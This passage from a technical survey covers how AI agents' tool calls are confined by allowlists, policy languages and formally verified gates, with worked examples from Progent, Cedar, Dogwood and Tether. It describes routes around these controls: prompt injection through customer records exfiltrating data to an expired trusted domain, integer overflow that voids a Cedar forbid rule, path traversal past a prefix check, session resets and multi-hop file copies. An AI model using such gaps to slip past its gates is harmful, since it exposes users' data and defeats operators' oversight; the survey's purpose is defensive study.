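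Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, adopt a stricter principle: nothing the model states can widen its permissions. The model attaches claims to each call about its purpose, target and size, and a server checks them against its own records. For a numerical limit, it requires

amount in the call ≤ amount the model declared ≤ amount the user's request authorises.

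The check refuses a call if it finds a contradiction, and sends the call to a person if information is missing or uncertain. If everything matches, the call still needs the authorisation it would have needed without an explanation. In 136 scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, the check admitted none of the 96 designated contradictions. This result shows that the software follows its design, but it doesn't measure how often real attacks would produce a contradiction.

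### Permissions in a program's types

Some agents write short programs that combine several tool calls. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the agent write these programs in Scala, whose compiler can check which permissions a program uses before it runs. Each permission is a capability, a value that a program must hold to use a resource, such as a file handle for a file. The operator decides which capabilities exist, for example access to one document database and one output file. Explicit lists limit which commands the programs can run and which network hosts they can reach.

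The compiler records in a function's type which capabilities the function may use. A function that writes to file f has {f} in its type. A function with an empty set is pure, meaning it can compute a result but can't write, print or send anything. A restricted "safe mode" bans language features, such as unchecked type conversions, that would let a program hide a capability from its type. Some checks still happen while the program runs, such as checking whether a path lies inside the permitted folder.

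Secret files arrive in a wrapper that accepts only pure functions. The program can have a trusted local model summarise a secret contract, but the summary stays wrapped. The user can read the summary in a terminal, while the agent receives only asterisks.

This approach can stop the leak through a choice between "green" and "red", which a gate could not. The leaking agent's program would not compile, because it would have to upload from inside a pure function. The compiler checks the whole program, including branches that a particular run doesn't take. However, Odersky and colleagues exclude leaks through timing and termination from their claims.

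The guarantee also weakens when a program runs an external command, because the compiler can't check what that command does. Only the list of permitted commands then protects the system. Odersky and colleagues recommend listing specific safe commands and adding a sandbox. One of their examples of a safe command, the build tool sbt, runs code from the project's build file, so an agent that can edit that file can still run any command.

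### What the restrictions prevented and cost

The table compares results without and with each restriction. AgentDojo and ASB test agents against injected instructions. SafeAgentBench tests a simulated household robot on hazards such as pouring water onto a laptop. SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real software issues. For the secrets test, Odersky and colleagues gave a coding agent access to confidential files and tried to make it reveal them, comparing unwrapped with wrapped secrets.

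| Study | Year | Benchmark | Agent | Attacks or hazards | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 2025 | AgentDojo | gpt-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Reported as maintained |
| Shi and colleagues | 2025 | ASB | gpt-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | Reported as comparable |
| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | SafeAgentBench | Household robot | 0–78.57%, by hazard → 0% | 58.62% → 54.26% |
| Odersky and colleagues | 2026 | Secrets test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% → 0% | 83.3% → 99.2% |
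| Odersky and colleagues | 2026 | Secrets test | MiniMax M2.5 | 8.4% → 0% | 88.3% → 90.0% |
| Odersky and colleagues | 2026 | SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | Not measured | 43.3% → 41.7% |

Progent's figures provide little evidence about monotonic confinement, because these experiments automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. The figures mainly measure how well gpt-4o writes policies and resists injected text while doing so. The first policy, without updates, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. With human review the rate was 0%, assuming the reviewer always rejects unrestricted money transfers and malicious recipients. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so such a reviewer would have had few decisions to make. Shi and colleagues also excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. A list of permitted calls can't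 prevent these attacks.

The zeros reported in AgentSpec are for hazards that the rule writers knew about. They wrote 12 rules for 250 cases, and one rule about pouring covered 96 of those cases. That rule works like a small allowlist because it lets the robot pour only onto objects listed as safe to wet.

The rise in completed tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be an artefact. Odersky and colleagues report that the model, when given unwrapped secrets, often ran out of turns or time, or stopped to warn the user about an injection. They also ran AgentDojo with two other models. No attack succeeded in 963 attempts against gemini-2.5-pro. One counted as successful against o4-mini-high because the agent had quoted a hotel review that contained the attacker's recommendation. They describe task completion as comparable to that of CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks untrusted data while a program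 runs. But with o4-mini-high on office tasks, their system's completion rate was much lower, at 52.86% compared with 81.4% for CaMeL.

### When the gate refuses

A Progent rule can respond to a forbidden call by ending the run, asking the user or returning an error message. By default it returns a message with the reason, the user's task and an instruction to try other tools or arguments. In the Slack example, the agent then posts the summary as planned. Agents that write Scala recover from compiler errors in a similar way. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs had to be retried, usually only once or twice. The agents' task completion rate was 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls, which Odersky and colleagues attribute partly to the compiler's feedback.

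Detailed feedback can also help an attacker. Zhu and Wang point out that an adversary can vary its proposals and learn from each refusal where the boundary lies, so they favour vaguer error messages. Repeated attempts also make a loose text pattern in a rule more dangerous than it looks, because the agent can keep going until something matches.

Over-refusal leaves tasks unfinished, as in the drop of about four percentage points on SafeAgentBench, and retries use up tokens. It also tires the people who must confirm risky actions, and Odersky and colleagues note that users with this "confirmation fatigue" tend to ignore the prompts. An operator tired of interruptions may eventually add "run any command" to the list.

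### Entries that go out of date

A list can become unsafe without anyone editing it, because the gate compares names and what a name refers to can change. For example, a project may end while its upload host stays on the list, or a software update may give a permitted command a new option that writes files.

In 2025, researchers at the security company Noma found this problem in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents. One domain on Agentforce's list of trusted web domains had expired, and the researchers bought it for five dollars (updategamers, 2025). In their proof of concept, instructions hidden in a customer record led the agent to send customer data to that domain. SecurityWeek noted that such an attack had a good chance of going undetected because the domain was trusted.

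A proof that the agent sends data only to listed domains would have remained valid throughout the attack, because the list contained the domain's name and the proof would not have covered who owned the domain.

Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and began enforcing trusted addresses more strictly on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. It also recovered the expired domain, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Stricter enforcement alone would not have closed this route while that domain was still on the list. According to Noma, quoted by Salesforce Ben, the new controls are also meant to keep the trusted domains properly maintained.

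Tools can change too, since whoever controls a tool can replace the code or description behind an approved name. Zhu and Wang keep the authoritative description of each tool in a separate registry because an attacker may control the one the model reads. They also require the server to reload the current facts before it carries out an action a person approved earlier. For a program file, the operator can record a digest, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and have the gate refuse the file if the digest changes. A web domain has no such fingerprint, so someone has to keep checking who owns it. The operator can at least give each entry an expiry date earlier than the domain's own, so the gate starts refusing a neglected domain before anyone else can buy it.

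## Proving that the gate enforces the list

A list of permitted actions has no effect unless code checks every call against it, and that code can contain mistakes. For example, it might skip the check when it retries a failed call. Engineers have tried to rule out such mistakes in two ways. Moon and Varshney proved the control loop of a small agent framework correct and generated the running program from the proved code. Amazon proved properties of a model of its policy evaluator, wrote the production version separately, and tests the two against each other every day.

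### A model that may propose anything

The proof about the counter treated requests as arbitrary numbers. Moon and Varshney likewise treat an AI's actions as arbitrary, using a technique called havoc. They work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represent the AI as a procedure that has a return type, Action, but no body. Because there is no code to determine the result, the verifier must account for every value of that type each time the program calls the procedure.

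For the coding agent, Action would have four variants: Read with a path, Run tests with a suite, Upload with a report and a host, and Hand over with a task and a number of units. A path or a host can be any string, so Havoc includes reading the machine's password file and uploading to an attacker's server, and the gate has to refuse both. Havoc doesn't include deleting a file, because no value of the type represents a deletion. The proof doesn't cover the parser that has to turn the model's text into a value of this type.

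The paper also describes the AI as a strategy that picks each action based on everything that has happened so far. In any run, a strategy produces some sequence of actions, however clever it is, and so does a model that chooses at random. Because havoc covers every sequence, it covers every strategy.

### Steps, events and the policy

The proof represents the gate as a labelled transition system,

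T = (S, A, E, s⁰, →),

where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions the AI may propose, E is the set of events at the boundary with the outside world, and s⁰ is the starting state. The arrow stands for the possible steps. A step

s —a/e→ s′

means that proposing action a in state s can produce event e and lead to state s′. In the allowlist formula, aₜ was an action that the software executes. Here a is only a proposal, and e is what comes of it. If the gate refuses, e is "no effect".

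A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is a condition on one such step. For uploads, it could require any report sent to go to a listed host. A refusal sends nothing, so it satisfies this condition.

Moon and Varshney also require that at least one step exists for every state and every action. This matters because if the system had no step for some malicious proposal, no run would contain that proposal, and a theorem about all runs would not cover it.

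### An abstract gate and a detailed one

A direct proof about a real gate would have to account for its logs, lookup tables and error handling in every case. Refinement splits the proof into two parts. The engineer writes an abstract model M, with just enough detail to state the policy, and a detailed model I of the program, then proves that M obeys the policy and that every step of I matches a step of M.

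For the coding agent's uploads, M needs to track only one number, U, the units used so far. We ignore hand-overs here, so nothing is reserved and the ceiling stays at 100. When the AI proposes uploading a report to host h, M sends the report and adds 2 to U if h is on the list and U + 2 ≤ 100. Otherwise, M does not send the report and U stays the same.

The detailed gate I stores the balance b, which starts at 100, and a log of all proposals. If b ≥ 2 and its lookup finds the host, it makes a network request and subtracts 2 from b. Otherwise it makes no request. It adds a line to the log in either case.

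A state of M and a state of I match when b = 100 − U, whatever the log contains. Two events match when both send the same report to the same host, or when neither has any effect. The refinement then has to meet three conditions:

- **Initial match.** The two starting states match. Here U = 0 and b = 100, so they do.
- **Step simulation.** Take any matching pair of states and any step that I can make on an action a. M can make a step on the same action that produces a matching event and ends in a matching state.
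- **Safety preservation.** For each such pair of steps, if M's step satisfies M's policy, then I's step satisfies I's policy. Suppose both policies require a listed host for any report sent, M's also requires U′ ≤ 100 after the step, and I's requires b′ ≥ 0. Since b′ = 100 − U′, the first requirement implies the second.

M itself must satisfy its policy for every sequence of actions. Its rule tests the host directly, and the induction used for the counter also shows that U never exceeds 100.

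### One upload allowed and one refused

Suppose the agent has read ten files and run the tests four times, so U = 30 and b = 70. It then proposes uploading a report to reports.example.org, which is on the list. I finds the host on the list, checks that 70 ≥ 2, makes the request and reduces b to 68. Given the same action, M sends the report and raises U to 32. The events match, and the states match because 68 = 100 − 32. I's step therefore satisfies I's policy, because M's step satisfies M's.

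Then an injected instruction leads the model to propose uploading the same report to files.attacker.example. The lookup fails, so I makes no request, leaves b at 68, and records the refusal in its log. M has no effect either, and U stays at 32. The states still match and no report has left, so both policies hold.

The proof splits into cases by whether the host is listed and whether the balance is sufficient. These few cases cover every possible upload, so the proof doesn't have to check particular hosts and balances.

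Now suppose the programmer forgot to subtract the 2 units. After the first upload, b is still 70 while U is 32, so the states no longer match and step simulation fails. The verifier would reject the proof even though that upload broke no rule and a test with a single upload would pass. The program would not exceed its ceiling until the thirty-sixth upload.

### The soundness theorem

The theorem states that if M satisfies its policy on every sequence of actions and I refines M, then every run of I satisfies I's policy at every step, whatever strategy chooses the actions.

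The proof is by induction on the steps of the run. For any strategy and any run of I that it can produce, the initial match gives M a starting state that matches I's. If the states match after some number of steps and I takes its next step on whatever action the strategy proposes, step simulation gives M a step on the same action, again ending in matching states. M therefore has a run with exactly the same actions as the run of I. Because M obeys its policy on all sequences of actions, it obeys it on this one, and safety preservation transfers this result to I step by step.

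The induction does not depend on how the strategy made its choice. Moon and Varshney used Dafny to check the argument as well as the individual lemmas. The theorem guarantees only safety, so a gate that refused every call would also satisfy the policy.

A corollary extends the result to the deployed program by adding the premise that every effect the program has on the outside world corresponds to an event in I. Every real effect then satisfies the policy. Dafny can't check the added premise because it concerns the program's surroundings, and the theorem doesn't cover effects that bypass the gate.

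### What the PocketFlow proof covers

PocketFlow represents an agent's workflow as a graph. Each node does some work and emits a label, and the framework follows the edge with that label to the next node. Larger frameworks such as LangChain have a similar loop at their core. Moon and Varshney used Dafny to verify the loop for an interface with four kinds of action. They proved that every recorded read has a path under the workspace root, every recorded tool call is to a listed tool, and the step count never exceeds its maximum.

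Proving these statements required a stronger invariant, as it did for the variable ceiling. One of the extra clauses ties the length of the recorded history to the step count.

Language models wrote most of the formal material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the source code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote specifications and proofs and repaired the ones that Dafny rejected. Dafny checks each proof regardless of who wrote it, which reduces the need to trust the models. However, Dafny will accept a proof of a specification that requires nothing, so the paper adds separate tests for empty specifications.

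The pipeline ran four times on two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents before answering. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Dafny accepted every final proof and checked each path through a workflow in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Its compiler then translated the verified code into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python program recorded only permitted events.

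Two of the proved rules are weaker than their descriptions suggest. The paper's final lemma states the read rule as StartsWith(path, workspace root). Taken literally, this checks only the text of the path, so "workspace/../keys" passes and the agent can read a file outside the workspace without violating the theorem. The tool rule checks only whether a tool is on a list and places no conditions on its arguments. To restrict arguments as a policy language can, an operator would have to add those rules to the specification and extend the proof.

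### Whether the guarantee weakens as models improve

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not depend on the model's capability, because "an agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it". Training and monitoring depend on assumptions about the model, which become harder to verify as it improves. A verified gate instead relies on ordinary software matching its specification, which installing a better model does not change.

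The theorem holds however capable the model is, because it covers every strategy a model could use. The corollary's premise is less secure, because it can fail if a model exploits a flaw in the parser, the Python runtime or the operating system. Such a flaw can exist for years without harm because nobody knows how to exploit it. The paper cites Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let a program gain privileges it should not have had and that existed for nearly a decade before researchers disclosed it in April 2026. A more capable model may be better at finding such flaws, which would make the premise more likely to fail under attack. Moon and Varshney exclude these flaws from the guarantee and recommend running the verified gate inside a sandbox. Their claim that the guarantee is independent of the model's capability therefore applies only to the modelled boundary, not to the whole deployed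 system.

Nobody has yet shown that the method works for an interface with dozens of kinds of action, and the paper lists this as future work. Each action has to preserve each clause of the invariant, so four actions and five clauses require 20 small proofs, while forty actions and thirty clauses would require 1,200. Many of these proofs would be trivial, because most actions leave most of the state unchanged, but the proofs for actions that share a balance or a lock would not be. The model of PocketFlow also leaves out concurrency, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that makes several tool calls at once.

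### Cedar's rule for deciding

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon designed it for applications with human users but has since adapted it to agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts traffic between an agent and its tools and evaluates each request against Cedar policies. Once an operator attaches a policy to the gateway, AWS says, the gateway blocks any request that no policy allows.

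A policy consists of an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that can name a user, an action and a resource, and optional conditions. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a refund tool to run only for a user named John and only for amounts below $500. Two policies for the coding agent might read:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"Upload", resource)
when { context.input.host == "reports.example.org" };

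forbid(principal, action == Action::"Upload", resource)
when { context.label == "sensitive" };
```

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives the same decision rule as Progent. Cedar allows a request exactly when at least one permit policy evaluates to true and no forbid policy does. It denies an upload to an unlisted host because no permit policy matches. It also denies an upload of a sensitive file to reports.example.org, because the forbid policy overrides the matching permit policy.

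Under this rule, Cedar ignores a policy whose condition causes an error, because the policy doesn't evaluate to true. Ignoring a permit is safe, since the request then needs some other permit, but ignoring a forbid can let a request through.

Suppose the operator permits all hand-overs and adds a policy that forbids one when the units already used plus the units requested exceed 100. Cedar stores integers in 64 bits. If the agent requests a number close to the largest that fits, the addition overflows and causes an error. Cedar then ignores the forbid policy and allows the hand-over. The operator can avoid this by moving the test into the permit policy, so that it applies only when the sum is at most 100. An overflow would then make Cedar ignore the permit policy and refuse the request by default.

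### Proofs about a model, tests of the program

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how Amazon checks the evaluator. Its engineers wrote a model of it in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, and proved seven properties:

- If any forbid policy is satisfied, Cedar denies the request.
- If no permit policy is satisfied, Cedar denies the request.
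- If Cedar allows a request, some permit policy was satisfied.
- The order of the policies, and any duplicates, make no difference.
- Cedar's shortcut of examining only the relevant policies gives the same decision as examining all of them.
- A policy that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a user.
- Every function terminates.

The overflow example violates none of these properties. The first concerns a forbid policy that is satisfied, and the sixth concerns type errors, which don't include overflow. Most of the effort went into the sixth, since the validator accounts for 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof.

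The program that handles real requests is separate from the proved Lean model. It is written in Rust and has 15,693 lines, compared with the model's 1,673. Disselkoen and colleagues considered running the Lean code instead, but decided against it because few developers know Lean, it lacks many libraries, and it compiles to C code that is hard to debug. They also judged that the tools for proving Rust programs directly were not ready.

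Instead, they generate millions of random policies and requests, run both programs on them, and investigate every case where the results differ. The quality of this check depends on the inputs. Policies generated blindly mostly refer to things that don't exist, so the generator first creates a description of an application's data and then writes policies and requests to fit it. Even so, in a typical run 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false" and tested very little. A new generator reduced this to 9.7%.

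The proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that made it run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed that bug because those inputs are so rare. Testing found another 21 bugs in various components. In one, the Rust program accepted IP addresses containing octal numbers but the Lean model didn't, which matters for a list of hosts because 010 is eight in octal and ten in decimal. In another, the mistake was in the model rather than the Rust program.

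The random tests missed some bugs. The most worrying for an allowlist was an error in the operation that checks group membership, such as whether a user belongs to a team. The policy parser, which has no Lean model, also accepted some malformed policies. The engineers have fixed all the bugs they list, but the production code could still contain a bug of the same kind without contradicting any of the seven theorems.

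### Asking questions about the policies

A correct evaluator still allows the wrong actions if the policies permit them. Cedar's designers restricted the language so that an SMT solver, the kind of program Progent uses to compare policies, can check properties of the policies across all possible requests.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example from a photo-sharing application. One long policy let people view their own photos and any public image. A developer split it into shorter policies and moved the privacy rule into a separate forbid policy. The analysis reported the new set as "less permissive" because the forbid policy overrode the owners' permission to view their own private photos. Attaching the privacy rule to the permit policy for public images instead made the new set equivalent to the original.

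Such answers are reliable only if the translation from policies to logic is correct. Cutler and colleagues proved it correct in 2024, but only on paper. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports a proof in Lean that covers the full language. It shows that an analysis never misses a violation or reports a false one, provided that the solver is correct and everything the policies refer to exists in the application's data. The models took 158 hours of work and the proofs took 505. Proofs for five analyses, including one that checks whether one set of policies allows everything another allows, then took only seven hours.

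A demonstration tool built on these analyses found probable mistakes in three of eight published sample applications. The median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve. The production service runs a Rust version, which Amazon tests daily against the Lean original.

An engineer could use the comparison to find the overflow problem by checking whether the version with the forbid allows anything that the version with the test in the permit refuses. The two agree whenever the sum fits in 64 bits, so any counterexample must be an overflow. But the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both versions share. For example, both allow a hand-over of minus 50 units, since Cedar's integers can be negative. To find this mistake, the engineer would have to think to check directly whether the policies ever allow a negative number.

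In his talk *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) proposes also using a solver on the agent's plan. The agent would write its whole plan as a logical program, and the solver would check before execution that everything the plan could do is within the operator's rules. Meijer gives the example of a car dealer's chatbot that must not sell below a floor price, but reports no measurements.

### What remains to be trusted

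Each route leaves different parts in the trusted base.

| Part | PocketFlow proof | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| The rules themselves | Trusted | Trusted, though analysis can answer specific questions about them |
| The logic of the decision | Proved | Proved for the Lean model |
| The code that runs | Output of a trusted compiler | Separate Rust program, tested against the model |
| Turning text into typed input | Trusted parser for the AI's output | Tested parser for policies; trusted code to build each request |
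| Facts about the run so far | Inside the proof | Supplied by the application |
| Carrying out the permitted action | Trusted | Trusted |
| Tools behind the proofs | Dafny's verifier | Lean, plus an SMT solver for analysis |

PocketFlow has fewer steps between proof and running code, since nobody rewrites the verified logic by hand. Cedar has much more evidence about the code that runs. Testing it uncovered 21 disagreements and errors, which suggests how many mistakes a separate implementation can accumulate, even with a precise model to follow. For a gate with a handful of actions, generating the code from the proof seems the better choice. A company with many tools and frequently changing rules would probably do better with Cedar, because it can change its policies without redoing proofs about the evaluator.

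With either route, the action that runs has to be the one the gate checked. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work for a security company, point out in *From Intent to Execution Grant* that an "allow" decision doesn't guarantee this. Other code might change the recipient of a payment after the decision, or the approval might cover an earlier draft of the request. They propose tying each approval to the exact action and letting the software use it only once. In each of 100 trials of their prototype, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one approval produced exactly one success. They do not present this as evidence that the prototype is ready for production.

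How each system handles earlier events matters most for the coding agent. PocketFlow's step counter is part of the verified state, so the proof covers a whole run. Each Cedar decision depends only on the request and the data that arrives with it. If the application fails to count some of the units used, Cedar can correctly compare the reported total with 100 and still let the agent exceed the limit, because none of Cedar's theorems cover the code that does the counting.

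## Writing and proving rules that depend on earlier actions

One of the Cedar policies for the coding agent forbids the upload of a sensitive report, but Cedar only reads the label "sensitive" from the request. Other software has to decide which reports deserve the label, and the right answer can change during a run. Suppose the agent gains a Copy action, which takes two paths inside the workspace, and the workspace contains a confidential list of servers called inventory.csv. The agent proposes three actions:

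1. Upload report.txt to reports.example.org.
2. Copy inventory.csv over report.txt.
3. Upload report.txt to reports.example.org.

Actions 1 and 3 are the same call with the same arguments, but action 1 is harmless and action 3 leaks the inventory. A gate that checks each call in isolation must permit both or refuse both. Distinguishing them requires a stateful policy, which is a set of rules whose result depends on earlier actions. The engineer can log past calls and write rules about the log, or label each file and update the labels as data moves.

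### Rules over a log of past calls

The AWS Open Source Blog introduced Dogwood in August 2026 as "runtime verification for AI agents". Dogwood is a policy language that extends Cedar, and its rules can include temporal conditions, which refer to earlier events in the agent's session. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that the interpreter checks each condition against the event log and puts the result in an extra field of the request. Cedar then evaluates the request as usual. Each call adds a request event to the log when the agent makes it and a response event when it completes. A call denied by a policy adds an error instead of a response, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*.

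A rule that requires approval before an upload might read:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"Upload", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"ApproveUpload"::response{
    input.report: context.input.report,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The operator `formerly within 1h` checks for a matching event in the past hour. The line about `input.report` requires the approval to be for the report in the current call, so approval of one report doesn't release another. In AWS's example, a trading agent may sell shares only after an approval for the same stock and number of shares.

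Rules of this form test only whether an approval exists. One approval therefore covers any number of identical sales within the hour, unless another rule limits them or the software makes each approval usable only once, as Wu and colleagues propose. The upload rule is also weak because the approval names a file but doesn't cover its contents. The agent could get report.txt approved and then overwrite it with the inventory.

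The order of events can close gaps like this. Marc Brooker, one of Dogwood's designers at AWS, gives the example of an agent that may push code to a shared repository only after the tests pass. With `formerly`, the agent could pass the tests, break the code and push it. The operator `since` prevents this:

```
!Action::"Edit"::request{} since within 24h
  Action::"RunTests"::response{ output.passed: true }
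```

This condition is true only if the tests passed within the past 24 hours and the agent has not asked to edit anything since.

Dogwood can also count events and add up amounts. In an AWS example that InfoQ describes, an agent with a $5,000 limit requests three $2,000 transfers at once. If the rule adds up responses, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and all three transfers go through. If it adds up requests, including the current one, the totals are $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, so the gate refuses the third. Adding up requests has the same effect as reserving units in the coding agent's balance.

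### What the log leaves out

A rule about the log can use only the events the log records. If an agent works through a general command shell, each event is a line of text that doesn't reliably show which files the command touched. To address this, AWS released a sandbox called Strands Box in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), it sends shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints that share one event history. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests after the agent reads a file of customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script to read the file. However, if the operator grants the agent direct access to a file, the history doesn't record reads of that file. Brooker acknowledges that the interpreters and network software add to the trusted base, and that a bug in them could let an action bypass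 the policy.

AWS documents several other limits in AgentCore, its managed service for agents:

- The log covers one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. A new session starts with an empty history. AWS warns that this resets any rate limit, and it would equally erase the record of a sensitive read. Trusted software should therefore choose the identifier, not code that the agent can write.
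- When an operator adds or changes a temporal policy, AWS ends the open sessions. An agent that already has a secret in its memory then continues with a clean record.
- A condition can look back at most 24 hours. A policy can contain three temporal operators, and an installation can have 25 temporal policies.

The largest drawback for a verifier is that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on temporal conditions. AWS says this is why it built a separate language instead of extending Cedar. In principle, an engineer could still analyse the rest of a policy by treating the extra field as an unknown true-or-false value. This would show what the policy allows for each value, but not whether the agent can bring about the value that matters. AWS also plans to let rules assert what must eventually happen. By Schneider's argument, the engine could check such a rule but could not enforce it by refusing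 calls.

AWS released another tool, Greenlight, in preview in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), it drafts policies from a company's documents and tool logs, uses automated reasoning to flag conflicts between the policies, and deploys the approved ones to AgentCore or Strands Box. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports that it also searches combinations of tool calls for a path that breaks a rule. Neither outlet reports whether the search covers Dogwood's temporal conditions, so that limit may still apply.

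### Copies of copies

Data that moves through several files is especially hard to track with a log. Suppose the agent copies inventory.csv to tmp.csv, copies tmp.csv to report.txt, and uploads report.txt. A rule that checks for a direct copy from inventory.csv to the uploaded file would find none. A second rule could check for two copies through an intermediate file, but it would miss a chain of three.

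Sistla and colleagues work out how fast the rules multiply. If m different actions can move data from one file to another, a chain of j moves can take mʲ forms. Rules for every chain of up to k moves therefore need

m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. With three such actions and chains of up to four moves, this is 120 patterns, and a fifth move evades them all. One broad rule could forbid the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a status report copied from a public template.

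This comparison comes from Sistla and colleagues, who built the competing system Tether at Google DeepMind and Google. They wrote the Dogwood rules themselves and did not run Dogwood on their benchmarks because they judged that Strands Box could not run the programs. But readers can check the argument about chains against the language itself, and AWS's quotas strengthen it. In Sistla and colleagues' simplest version, a rule for k copies uses k temporal operators, so AgentCore's limit of three operators excludes a pattern for four copies. Dogwood also has advantages over Tether, which keeps no counters and whose designers list action counts and rate limits as future work.

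### Labels and how they combine

Tether, which labels files and passes the labels on as data moves, uses four levels of confidentiality in its benchmark policy:

Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret.

σ(f) is the label of file f, and T is the label of the agent's context, the text the model is working from. x ⊑ y means that x is no more restrictive than y. The join of x and y, written x ⊔ y, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. On a single scale, the join is the more restrictive of the two, so Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive.

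Tether also has an integrity scale, Trusted < Untrusted, which it uses to keep untrusted data out of protected files. A full label pairs a sensitivity level with an integrity level, and Tether combines each part separately. If a script merges a sensitive file from a trusted source with a public file from an untrusted one, the result is labeled (Sensitive, Untrusted).

The main update rules, leaving aside labels for file names and locations, are these:

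| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| Read f | T becomes T ⊔ σ(f) |
| Write to f from the context | σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T |
| Copy f over g | σ(g) becomes σ(f) |
| Combine f₁ and f₂ into g | σ(g) becomes σ(f₁) ⊔ σ(f₂) |
| Upload f | No change |

For confidentiality, the coding agent needs one rule, which permits an upload of f only if T ⊔ σ(f) ⊑ Public. At the start, inventory.csv is Sensitive, and the other files and the context are Public.

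| Step | Proposed action | Decision | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload report.txt | Permit | None |
| 2 | Copy inventory.csv over tmp.csv | Permit | tmp.csv is Sensitive |
| 3 | Copy tmp.csv over report.txt | Permit | report.txt is Sensitive |
| 4 | Upload report.txt | Refuse | None |
| 5 | Copy template.txt over status.txt | Permit | status.txt stays Public |
| 6 | Upload status.txt | Permit | None |

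The same rule would refuse step 4 after any number of intermediate copies, and it still permits step 6.

The context label stayed Public because the agent moved the inventory without reading it. If the agent reads inventory.csv, T rises to Sensitive and the gate refuses every later upload, including status.txt. This is strict, but it prevents the agent from using its choice of harmless file to signal what it read. A file's label can fall again, for example when the agent copies a public template over the whole file, because the old contents are gone. Nothing lowers T, because the gate can't erase what the model has read. Many systems of this kind include a "declassify" action that lets a trusted party lower a label. Sistla and colleagues left it out because their policy didn't need it.

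CaMeL, the 2025 system that Odersky and colleagues used for comparison, applies labels to the values in a program instead of to files. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, extracts items such as an address from untrusted text. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may see it, and checks these labels before each call. An injected instruction can give the program a bad address but can't add a call.

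Designs like CaMeL rely on knowing in advance what each tool does with its arguments. This is reasonable for a Copy tool with a source and a destination, but a command such as "run cleanup.py" does not show which files the script will read or whether it will contact the network.

### Running a command to learn its effects

Tether finds out what a command does by running it in a disposable environment and deciding afterwards whether to keep the results:

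1. It puts a temporary layer over the file system. The command can read the existing files, but all its changes go to a scratch area.
2. A tracer records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open files, start programs, connect to the network and so on.
3. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
4. A component called Isolate translates the recording into a sequence of abstract actions. There are eleven of these, including read, write, copy, upload and gaining administrator rights.
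5. A monitor written in Lean checks each abstract action against the policy and updates the labels. If it permits every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

Ligatti and colleagues describe a monitor that holds actions back, but it can't postpone a network request whose reply the program needs. Tether can't either, so it checks the actions so far and then forwards or drops the request. If the command later breaks a rule, Tether can still discard the command's file changes but can't recall a request it has already forwarded.

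Isolate chooses the abstract action based on what a process has read. If a process writes a file after reading nothing, the action is a write. If it has read one file, the action is a copy, and if it has read several, the action is a combination. If the process prints anything to the terminal, Isolate reports that the agent has read every file the process read, because the output goes into the model's context. A script that examines the inventory and prints only "OK" therefore raises T to Sensitive.

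These choices are meant to overestimate the flow of data. System calls alone don't show which bytes a program used, so Tether is designed to raise some false alarms rather than miss a leak.

### Rules that no other rule can override

A policy in Tether's language contains rules about abstract actions, each with a condition, and a default for actions that no rule mentions. As in Cedar, one denial overrides any permission. A policy can also include other policies with the keywords "require" and "grant". Let L(s, a) be the decision from the policy's own rules, its default and its grants, and let R₁, …, Rₙ be the required policies. The combined policy permits action a in state s exactly when

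L(s, a) = allow and Rᵢ(s, a) = allow for every i.

It follows directly that nobody can bypass a required policy. If any Rᵢ denies the action, the combined condition is false regardless of L. Adding a rule, a grant or a more permissive default can change only L.

In Progent, a task policy can permit a call if the operator's fixed policy has no rule for it. In Tether, a required policy that ends with "default deny" prevents this by refusing any action it doesn't mention, and no task policy can reverse the refusal. Sistla and colleagues also proved in Lean that the order of the rules makes no difference and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged.

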